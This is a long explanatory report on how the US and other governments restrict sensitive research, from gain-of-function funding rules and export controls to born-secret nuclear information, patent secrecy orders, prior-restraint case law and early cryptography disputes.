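The select agent rules mainly govern which germs a laboratory keeps, though a few experiments need advance approval, such as some that would make a listed germ resistant to drugs. The rules do little to restrict experiments that make an unlisted virus, such as mousepox, more dangerous. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Many such experiments are harmless, and some help scientists develop vaccines, but a virus altered to spread more easily could start an epidemic if it escaped.

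The US government has tried to control the riskiest experiments mainly through its grants, under a series of policies that began in 2012 during the dispute over two bird flu papers. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research".

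The administration released the new policy on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced the release in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding any experiment that is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, infect new hosts or overcome a vaccine.

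If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, an agency can still fund it after an outside review. The process has several steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal falls under the policy, and the institution certifies that the application is truthful.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits.
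3. If the agency is interested in funding the work, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan that changes the experiment to keep it clear of the ban.
4. A single national review body, independent of the funding agency, considers the plan and makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days.

Each year, the review body can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said the policy did not apply. A scientist whose work unexpectedly crosses the policy's threshold must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for life sciences funding for up to five years.

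Even some scientists who want tighter rules worry that the wording is too vague, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The mousepox experiment may illustrate their concern. It clearly produced one of the seven outcomes, because the altered virus infected vaccinated mice. But mousepox does not infect people, so its potential to seriously harm society is less clear. The policy's definition of harm includes dangerous information, and reviewers might disagree about whether publishing the method was harm enough. Earlier policies relied more on lists of pathogens, which were easier to apply but let unlisted ones through.

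As of early December 2026, the policy is not fully in operation. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed instructions. The 2025 order suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous, and that suspension continues until the instructions and the review system are in place. The ban does not apply to purely computational biology unless it involves foreign people or institutions on a list of concern. However, the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

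The bigger gap is privately funded research outside federally funded institutions. An institution that takes federal life sciences funding must check all its research in the field and report risky projects that other funders support. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although it might be denied a grant later if it ignores them. According to a footnote in the U.S. Government policy, stopping all such research will require "additional statutory action".

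The same executive order led to a policy with the same weakness on synthetic DNA, which scientists can order by post. From October 2027, laboratories with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded buyers can go elsewhere, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for the checks. The organisation wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier. Bills in both chambers would move towards this.

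### Canada's combined law

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009 provides for licences and security clearances, and the Public Health Agency of Canada issues both. *Research Security in Canada and Foreign Jurisdictions*, a survey by the Council of Canadian Academies, lists universities, hospitals, public health laboratories and companies among those that must comply with the Act.

A Canadian laboratory needs a licence to work with most human pathogens, including many that are not on the American list. A scientist also needs a clearance under the Act, or an escort who has one, to enter an area where colleagues handle the most dangerous pathogens. Officials consider whether the applicant would be an undue risk to public health, safety or security. This gives them more discretion than the FBI, which uses a list of disqualifications.

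Canadian law uses the word "clearance" here for a decision about access to pathogens. The pathogens need not be secret and the scientist can publish, so the legal effect is closer to that of the American FBI assessment than to that of a Q clearance. The main difference from the United States is that Canada licenses a wide range of work with pathogens and adds vetting for the most dangerous part, while the United States requires registration only for select agents and controls much of the rest through funding.

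### Aerospace, defence and semiconductors

Aerospace companies need clearances to design stealth aircraft for the government, but they also own a lot of valuable unclassified technology, such as methods for making jet engine blades. Most chip companies do no classified work. The government controls unclassified technology in both industries mainly through export licences.

The US State Department licenses exports of weapons and other items on its munitions list, along with the technical data needed to make them. The Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, including advanced chips and the machines that make them. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and how the buyer plans to use it. For example, a company may need a licence to export a chip to China but not to Canada.

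Under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A conversation or a factory tour can count too. For example, if a chip company in Arizona lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read the settings for an advanced manufacturing process, it may need the same permission it would need to email those settings to Shanghai.

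The company applies for the licence, describing the engineer, the job and the technology. Officials may approve it with conditions, such as letting the engineer work on one process but not another. American citizens, permanent residents and refugees need no licence. The Commerce Department looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department considers every citizenship the person has held. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a British citizen could therefore count as British for a commercial chip and still raise questions about Iran for a missile part.

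Nationality matters for clearances too, but export officials care much less about character. An American engineer with large gambling debts would be a poor candidate for a Secret clearance, but could read the chip company's settings without a licence. The company also keeps control of its technology, so it can show the settings to any American, or publish them if it is willing to give up its trade secrets and no other law forbids it.

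In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, of breaking the rule, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. While working on an Air Force project to develop controls for drone wings, Roth had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data that was on the munitions list. He had also taken some of the data to China on a lecture tour. The project and its data were unclassified, so the students did not need clearances, but they did need export licences, which Roth had not obtained.

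Clearances would suit the semiconductor industry poorly, because chip companies pay for most of their own research and sell and recruit worldwide. More than a fifth of American science and engineering workers were born abroad, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). Many have become citizens, but a clearance requirement would exclude most of those who have not. A licence can instead give a particular engineer access to a particular process.

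The current administration wants to relax parts of both systems. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for faster clearances and less over-classification, because delays and unnecessary secrecy keep scientists out of defence work. In January 2026, the Commerce Department simplified its controls on drone exports to allies with strong export rules of their own.

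The rules differ in other jurisdictions. According to the CCA, anyone in Canada who wants to examine or possess certain military goods must register with the government, even if the goods never leave the country. Australia's defence minister can forbid people to publish controlled military or dual-use technology. European Union rules on transfers of dual-use technology do not cover basic scientific research or information already in the public domain.

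### Universities and Directive 189

American universities avoid most of these controls by doing fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. National Security Decision Directive 189, the Reagan administration's policy on such research, came out of an argument over Soviet spying. Officials in the early 1980s wanted to restrict scientific papers and conferences because American technology was helping the Soviet armed forces. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of technology, but found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss.

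President Reagan largely accepted the panel's view. His directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), makes classification the way to restrict results. It also bars agencies from putting other restrictions on how scientists do or report federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Officials therefore generally have to choose between classifying a project, which brings guards, clearances and lost applicants, and leaving the scientists alone. They are not supposed to create a category of research that is unclassified but too sensitive to publish.

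Scientists welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* at the time, warned that it contained a loophole. The exception for statutes is large, since Congress can pass new statutes and several old ones already restricted technology. A president can also withdraw the directive, and it protects neither industrial development nor proprietary research.

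Export rules now contain a similar exemption. *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), by the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, describes it as keeping fundamental research at universities outside export controls. A foreign student can therefore join most laboratories without an export licence. But the university can lose the exemption by letting a sponsor veto publication or decide which nationalities may take part. The exemption covers research results but not necessarily equipment, so sending a controlled laser to a colleague abroad may still require a licence.

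Later administrations have kept the directive. The government reaffirmed it in November 2001, two months after the September attacks. In 2010, Ashton Carter, then a senior Defense Department official, told the department not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless it classified them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noticed that his memorandum was nearly identical to one from 2008 and could not tell why the department needed another. Perhaps some contracting officers had not been following the first one.

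The newer rules cover scientists' foreign connections. In January 2021, President Trump signed a memorandum to protect federally funded research from foreign interference. Agencies have since developed rules that require researchers to disclose foreign support and positions and to take security training, and that bar some researchers from foreign talent recruitment programmes. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes these rules from classification and export controls because they deal with relationships and behaviour instead of information.

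The Defense Department keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk for improper technology transfer. Congress has barred the department from funding universities that do fundamental research with institutions covered by the list, and it extended the restrictions in the defence act for 2026, according to the Association of American Universities. Smith (2026), in *DOW Names 130 Foreign Institutions in Updated Tech Transfer Watch List*, reported in July that the latest version named 130 institutions.

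The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has gone further on its own. Its January 2026 announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, bars fundamental research awards to companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic science at American universities, plans a similar policy for the 2027 fiscal year. According to NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, senior researchers on NSF projects will not be allowed to collaborate on those projects with organisations on several government lists, hold positions at those organisations or take research support from them.

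Whether these rules are compatible with Directive 189 depends on what counts as a restriction. Scientists can still publish everything they find, but telling a chemist not to work with a colleague in Beijing affects how the chemist does the research, which the directive also protects. The directive's exception for statutes covers limits that Congress imposes. The National Science Foundation's plan is harder to reconcile with the directive, although the agency could argue that it is only choosing what to fund. The gain-of-function policy raises the same problem, because agencies can require a laboratory to restrict access and manage how it shares information from unclassified research.

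The Congressional Research Service concludes that the directive's framework has largely survived. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, also found in 2024 that its principles were still valid. But universities now check people more than was envisaged when the directive was written. The White House strategy proposes automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects where appropriate. Laboratories that do no secret work would then face checks similar to those that clearance holders already undergo.

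### Britain's vetting of foreign students

Britain vets some foreign students and researchers at its universities through immigration law. Since 2007, many foreign postgraduates have needed a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can get a visa to study sensitive subjects, such as some branches of nuclear physics, aerospace engineering and microbiology. The Foreign Office runs the scheme, which originally focused on knowledge that could help make weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, and now also covers advanced conventional military technology. In 2021, the government extended it to visiting and employed researchers.

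Applicants describe their planned research, their earlier studies and their funding. If officials refuse the certificate, the applicant cannot get a visa for that course but may still be able to study another subject. A student who later changes research topic may need a new certificate. Citizens of Britain, the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries do not need one.

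The certificate is not a clearance, because it gives nobody access to classified information, and the student may well publish the whole thesis. It partly serves the same purpose as the American deemed export rule, since British export law does not generally treat a conversation inside Britain as an export. But the British check comes earlier and applies to a field of study. An American university can admit a foreign student to do fundamental research and apply for an export licence only if the student later needs controlled technology, while a British university may have to wait for the Foreign Office to issue the certificate before the student can enter the country.

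### What decides the choice

Ownership and funding explain better than danger why some fields use clearances and others use licences. Stolen plague bacteria could kill far more people than a leaked recipe for a stealth coating, yet the engineer who works on the coating needs a clearance and the microbiologist does not. The government can decide who sees the recipe because it owns it. Plague occurs in nature and is described in many textbooks, so the government does not own it and instead regulates the laboratories that keep the bacteria.

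Licences also work best when there is something to count and inspect, such as a reactor, a freezer of pathogens or a shipment of chips. Deemed export rules extend licensing to knowledge, which is much harder to track because engineers can share it in conversations that an inspector may never find out about.

Governments use hybrids of clearances and licences when private owners hold something both dangerous and secret, as at the Urenco plant, or when the main worry is that an employee might misuse legitimate access. The select agent rules and the Canadian law address the risk of misuse by vetting people under a statute, without making their science secret. A government can therefore require background checks without classifying a field, but it needs a law to reach people it does not fund.

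## Can the government impose secrecy on scientists who never asked for access?

The government usually can't, but American law has two exceptions that apply even to scientists who use their own money and have never seen a government secret. One covers nuclear weapons and the materials that go into them, and the other covers inventions that someone tries to patent. In most other fields, officials must either ask a private scientist to keep quiet or persuade a judge to ban publication, which is very hard.

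Ordinary secrecy depends on a promise, and a scientist who never had a clearance has not made one. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but in 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his earnings from the book because he had broken the agreement. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (Kraemer and Gostin, 2012) explains that the government's power to block a scientific paper is likewise clearest when the findings are properly classified and the scientist obtained them through a clearance.

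### Nuclear information that is born secret

Congress created the nuclear exception in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. An early draft would have left basic nuclear science free and controlled only the related technology, but legislators found it hard to separate the two. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress decided to control nearly everything.

The law calls the controlled information Restricted Data. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, quotes the definition from the 1954 version of the Act, which is still in force. It covers "all data concerning (1) design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". It also covers all data on producing "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved into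 another category. The Department of Energy's short official definition, *Restricted Data*, replaces "data" with "information", so it covers sketches and ideas as well as tables of measurements.

The words "all data" are the basis of the born secret doctrine. Unlike the president's order, the Atomic Energy Act covers information even if the government does not own or control it and no official has decided that it should be secret. If a retired engineer uses library books to work out how to make a smaller warhead, the design is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even if no official has heard of it.

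Under the Act, the engineer is free to have the idea but commits a crime by passing the design to someone else with reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Quist points out that inventors might not even be allowed to keep their own notes, because they have no clearance.

Congress fixed the subjects that the doctrine covers, so officials can remove information from the category but cannot add a new field. They could not declare a dangerous virus Restricted Data, for example. They have removed a great deal since 1954, when Congress told them to declassify whatever they could publish without "undue risk".

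Officials also apply the doctrine less strictly than its wording suggests. Under procedures dating from 1967 and 1972, scientists can openly study most new methods of enriching uranium until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities. Since 1998, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary has been able to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. In practice, then, someone has to decide that the information is secret, which is fairer to private scientists because they are more likely to find out that they have a secret before they break the law.

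### Private companies with nuclear secrets

SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) was the first technology the department classified under the 1998 rule. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed this way of enriching uranium with lasers. A small, cheap enrichment plant would appeal to electricity companies, but also to a government that wanted to hide a bomb programme. On 26 June 2001, the energy secretary determined that some of the privately generated information about SILEX was Restricted Data.

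American law could not by itself bind a laboratory in Sydney, but the two governments had signed an agreement in 1999 about protecting the technology. Companies with the right clearances could keep working on the project after the decision, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant in North Carolina that would have used the technology.

Similar questions had arisen earlier over fusion. Quist reports that they arose in the late 1960s and early 1970s about Restricted Data that a private fusion company had generated. The best-known company in this position was KMS Fusion, which wanted to produce energy by crushing pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers. The physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb, and the company's leading physicist, Keith Brueckner, had advised the government on classified work. The Atomic Energy Commission treated some of the research as secret even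 though KMS was paying for it, and the company continued its work under an agreement with the Commission. In 1974, KMS produced some of the first fusion reactions from fuel compressed by lasers.

In the mid-to-late 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, and all four did. The companies had accepted access permits to see Restricted Data, so they were not complete outsiders. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, was not an outsider either. In 1950, the Commission objected to an article he had written for *Scientific American* about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

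Because the companies and the magazine cooperated, no court had to decide whether Congress can make a private person's idea secret. Nuclear companies have good reasons to cooperate, since a company that wants to enrich uranium will need a government licence anyway and may also hope to sell to the government. The only case to reach a court involved a political magazine, which had less to lose.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

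To get a patent, an inventor has to describe the invention well enough for someone skilled in the field to make it, and the Patent Office normally publishes the description. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication. Staff at the Patent Office screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies and send the worrying ones to the military or another interested agency. If the head of that agency decides disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

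A secrecy order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. While it is in force, the inventor cannot receive the patent, and neither the inventor nor anyone else who knows about the invention may disclose it without permission. Inventors who disobey can lose their patent rights and go to prison for up to two years (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). Inventors cannot avoid the order by applying for a patent abroad, because that requires a licence.

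Secrecy orders come in three types. The mildest lets the inventor use the technology fairly freely and apply for patents in certain friendly countries, as long as nobody exports it illegally. Another requires the inventor to protect the application like any other classified document. The third, a general order, covers everything else.

*Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video, gives the latest available count, 6,543 secrecy orders in force in fiscal year 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, gives 6,471 for the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the Navy and Air Force accounted for 281 of them.

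These totals greatly exaggerate the effect on private inventors, because most orders cover inventions by government employees and contractors. Private inventors received 43 new orders in 2018, none of the 356 issued in 2024, and 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls orders on private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders, constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens and businesses from speaking.

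Private inventors get little warning, since the current list of sensitive technologies is secret. The government later released a 1971 version, which included solar generators and inflatable boats. Nestor argues that officials could publish more of today's list without helping an enemy, because Britain has released a similar list with few deletions.

Inventors can ask for compensation, but in 1980 a congressional committee described this right as "more illusory than real". It is hard to prove how much money an invention would have made when nobody was allowed to sell it. Inventors can also petition the Patent Office to lift the order, but the office forwards the petition to the relevant defence agency, which may be the one that asked for the order.

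The Act affects only people who apply for patents, which leaves a large gap. In 1979, the director of the National Security Agency, which had recently been in a dispute over a secrecy order on an encryption device, said there would have been "no question" of an order if the inventor had published in an academic journal instead. An American inventor can also publish first and still apply for a patent within a year. Nestor thinks changes to patent law in 2013 made this more attractive, by protecting inventors who publish early against rivals who disclose the same idea later. So the Act is a poor way to control scientists who want to publish, and works best on companies that want to keep their inventions secret until they have a patent.

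Courts have not decided whether secrecy orders violate the right to free speech. Nestor found only two cases that raised the question. In one, the inventors of a system to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles sued the Air Force after it lifted their secrecy order. A judge ruled in 2015 that they could not challenge the restriction on their speech because it had already ended. If they had sued earlier, the government might have argued that the case could not go ahead without revealing secrets.

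Another inventor sued the defence and energy departments for refusing to impose a secrecy order on his patent application, which described what he said was a cheap, fast way to enrich uranium. In 2007, a judge called the danger that someone would read the application and cause a nuclear catastrophe "too remote and generalized". Nestor thinks this statement casts doubt on all secrecy orders. That seems too strong, because the judge was deciding only whether this inventor had suffered the kind of injury that lets a person sue.

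### What a court requires before it will ban publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. Readers may never learn that a blocked work exists, whereas if the government prosecutes an author after publication, they can at least judge the work for themselves. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a scandal-mongering newspaper, but it accepted that the government could prevent publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

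The leading case on national security is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), usually called the Pentagon Papers case. Two newspapers had obtained a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them from printing it. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. In a short joint opinion, the Court said only that the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints, and each of the nine justices also wrote separately.

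Lawyers usually quote the test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart thought that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. There would have been no majority without Stewart and White, which is partly why later courts have taken this standard seriously.

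The troopship example shows how demanding the test is. An enemy who learns the sailing date can sink the ship that week, and nobody can bring the soldiers back. Most dangerous science leads to harm less directly. If a paper explains how to make a virus more infectious, someone still has to read it, decide to misuse it, obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory. The damage might be irreparable, but it would be hard to call direct or immediate. Mark and Scher expect that a law making some private AI research secret would have to pass the same test.

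Winning such a case does not protect an author from prosecution. In the Pentagon Papers case, White warned the newspapers that they might still face criminal charges. But prosecution is risky for the government, because a public trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak. Mark and Scher found that prosecutions over Restricted Data are especially rare. When the government charged Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 with giving Israel documents that included nuclear weapons data, it used the espionage laws instead of the Atomic Energy Act.

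The government can sometimes require a licence for speech, as cities do for parades. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that they would have approved it, but it convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the censorship system lacked several safeguards:

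- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- The censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.
- The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film.

Other cases require clear, narrow criteria, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike what someone wants to say. The Court has since relaxed some of these requirements for permits that don't depend on what is said, such as permits for large gatherings in parks. A scheme to review scientific papers for dangerous content could not use that exception.

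Secrecy orders on patents would do badly under the *Freedman* rules. The agency does not have to go to court, it can renew the order indefinitely, and the inventor must start any challenge. Judges relied on similar defects in the 1990s when they ruled against the licensing requirement for exporting encryption software in *Bernstein v. Department of State*. A court might treat patents differently because an inventor is asking the government for a valuable privilege, but the order also stops the inventor from discussing the invention with anyone else.

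### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978, *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had an economics degree and had taken a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading public sources, touring weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewing people who worked there. He then wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editors thought that voters could not debate nuclear weapons properly while the government kept the basic facts secret.

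The magazine sent the department a draft in March 1979. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and asked the editors not to publish it. When they refused, the government sued in federal court in Wisconsin. Its lawyers argued that the design was born secret, so it did not matter that Morland had worked it out himself. They distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which they said were history, because the hydrogen bomb was a weapon in current use. They also said the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed the government to ask for an injunction, a court order forbidding someone to do something.

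Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article on 9 March, saying he would have to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. The magazine's lawyers accepted Q clearances to read the secret evidence. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to promise not to publish what they learned, so the lawyers could not tell their clients what the government had said about the article.

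Later that month, Warren replaced the temporary ban with a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial. He acknowledged that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that a country would need a large industry and skilled scientists to build the bomb. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He wrote that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", whereas a mistaken ruling against it would only restrict its freedom to publish. He decided that the government had met the standard set in the Pentagon Papers case.

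The secret then began to come out in other ways. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library that contained detailed information about hydrogen bombs. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the injunction. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that officials' court statements had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right, which nobody could have known from public sources.

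Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own version of the design in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case, arguing that there was nothing left to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. In 1980, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone involved.

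The case is weak evidence of what courts would do now. Warren was a trial judge making a preliminary decision from written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined. The appeals court never ruled on whether he was right, so other judges do not have to follow him. No court has ruled on the born secret doctrine since. The only publishers the government has taken to court for refusing to cooperate over Restricted Data are *The Progressive* and a California student newspaper involved in the same dispute.

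The case gives officials only limited support for arguing that a judge will ban a scientific article if the possible harm is terrible enough. Warren had a statute that expressly authorised injunctions, and the article was about the most destructive weapon ever built. He also interpreted "immediate" generously, since the government claimed only that publication would increase the risk of other countries getting the bomb, perhaps years later. A judge who read Stewart's test more literally could have ruled for the magazine on the same facts. Even with these advantages, the government kept the article out of print for only about six months.

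### The bird flu papers

Officials can avoid the constitutional problem by asking scientists to keep a secret voluntarily. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists did this without being asked. Leo Szilard and others feared that published research on splitting uranium would help Nazi Germany build a bomb. In April 1940, a Navy admiral told them to arrange any censorship themselves, because the government would do nothing. By June, a committee of scientists was reviewing papers before journals published them.

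One paper they held back showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists concluded from a faulty measurement that it would not, and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the system did not stop every sensitive paper. In the same year, an American journal published one with a clue to the use of plutonium in a bomb, and the British embassy protested.

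The best-known modern request for secrecy was about bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

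In December 2011, an expert board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department passed on the request, and the journals delayed the papers while they considered it. Many flu researchers objected that public health laboratories needed to know which mutations to look for. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full within a few months. The Dutch government, by contrast, had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

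While the papers were still on hold, Kraemer and Gostin concluded that the American request was constitutional because it was not binding and carried no penalty. The First Amendment limits what the government can force people to do, but officials can express an opinion and try to persuade. Journals can refuse such requests. In 2005, the health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a mathematical model of how terrorists could poison the milk supply with botulinum toxin, and the journal published it anyway.

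A request becomes an unconstitutional order if officials back it with threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it mentioned in its letters that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited distributors to see what they had done. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed a gun-rights group to sue a New York regulator who allegedly offered to overlook insurers' violations if they stopped doing business with the group. Judges in these cases look at whether the official has power over the person, how the official phrased the request, and whether it came with a threat.

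The government was paying for both bird flu projects, which makes this harder to judge, because the scientists had reason to worry about their next grants even if nobody threatened them. Kraemer and Gostin think officials could have violated the First Amendment if they had made the teams choose between publishing and keeping their funding. In 1991, a federal judge ruled for Stanford University when it objected to a contract that required its scientists to get government approval before publishing early results on artificial hearts. But that same year, the Supreme Court let the government forbid family planning clinics to use federal money for advice about abortion.

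In 2013, the Court ruled that the government could not require American groups fighting AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding. Broadly, officials can choose which activities to pay for, but they cannot use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded project. That distinction does not settle whether the government can restrict publication of the research it funds. The Stanford ruling favours scientists, but it came from a single trial judge. The government's 2026 policy on risky biology, which lets agencies attach conditions to how laboratories share their results, could give a higher court a reason to decide the question.

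## Why is cryptography the test case, from the 1970s to December 2026?

Cryptography is the study of making and breaking codes that keep information private. It is now mostly mathematics, which researchers do on ordinary computers and publish so that others can look for mistakes. The same mathematics protects government secrets and lets intelligence agencies read other countries' messages. Cryptography involves no dangerous material for inspectors to count, and most cryptographers have no classified contract that officials could use to keep them quiet. American officials have therefore tried nearly every means they have of controlling it. In December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering another, security clearances.

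### The end of the government monopoly

Until the 1970s, almost everyone who did advanced work on codes worked for a government. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed RSA, a practical system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and is still widely used. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had found the main ideas behind both by 1974. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, but outsiders had made the same discoveries by 1977.

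At least one early request for secrecy worked. In the early 1970s, IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's standard for protecting unclassified data. By 1974, its designers had discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA already knew. IBM strengthened the cipher against it and, after talks with the agency, kept the method secret. Nobody published it until 1990, when Shamir and Eli Biham, working in Israel, rediscovered it. The secret was easy for IBM to keep because only a few people at the company knew it. IBM had also protected its own cipher already, so its silence did not leave customers exposed.

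### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that its journal articles and conference talks on cryptography might break the export rules for weapons, which covered encryption equipment and technical data about it. On his reading, authors might need a State Department licence before foreigners could read or hear their work. Meyer signed as a private member and gave his home address. Reporters soon discovered that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which said he had acted on his own.

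The letter frightened people for a few months. The society told authors they were responsible for complying with the rules. While its lawyers studied the question, MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for one, though it later sent them out. At a Cornell University conference that October, Hellman gave talks that two of his students had planned to give, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could protect a professor better than a student.

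In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Few cryptographers knew about this opinion until Congress held hearings in 1980, so for two years they had to guess whether they were risking prosecution. Also in 1980, the State Department announced that its rules did not cover general mathematics with no direct application to code equipment.

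Meanwhile, the government had tried imposing secrecy orders on patent applications. In April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. Another covered the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios that Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed at their own expense.

Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly that the order violated academic freedom, and the government withdrew it in June. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later attributed the order to a bureaucratic mistake. Nicolai's group, which had no university to defend it, went to the press and to Congress, and the government lifted the group's order in October. The orders delayed one invention by about two months and the other by about six, and drew far more attention to both than ordinary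 patents would have.

In 1980, the National Science Foundation told Adleman that the NSA wanted to fund part of his next project. He objected, reasonably fearing that the agency might classify his results if it paid for the work. The Foundation eventually agreed to fund the whole project itself.

### Voluntary review

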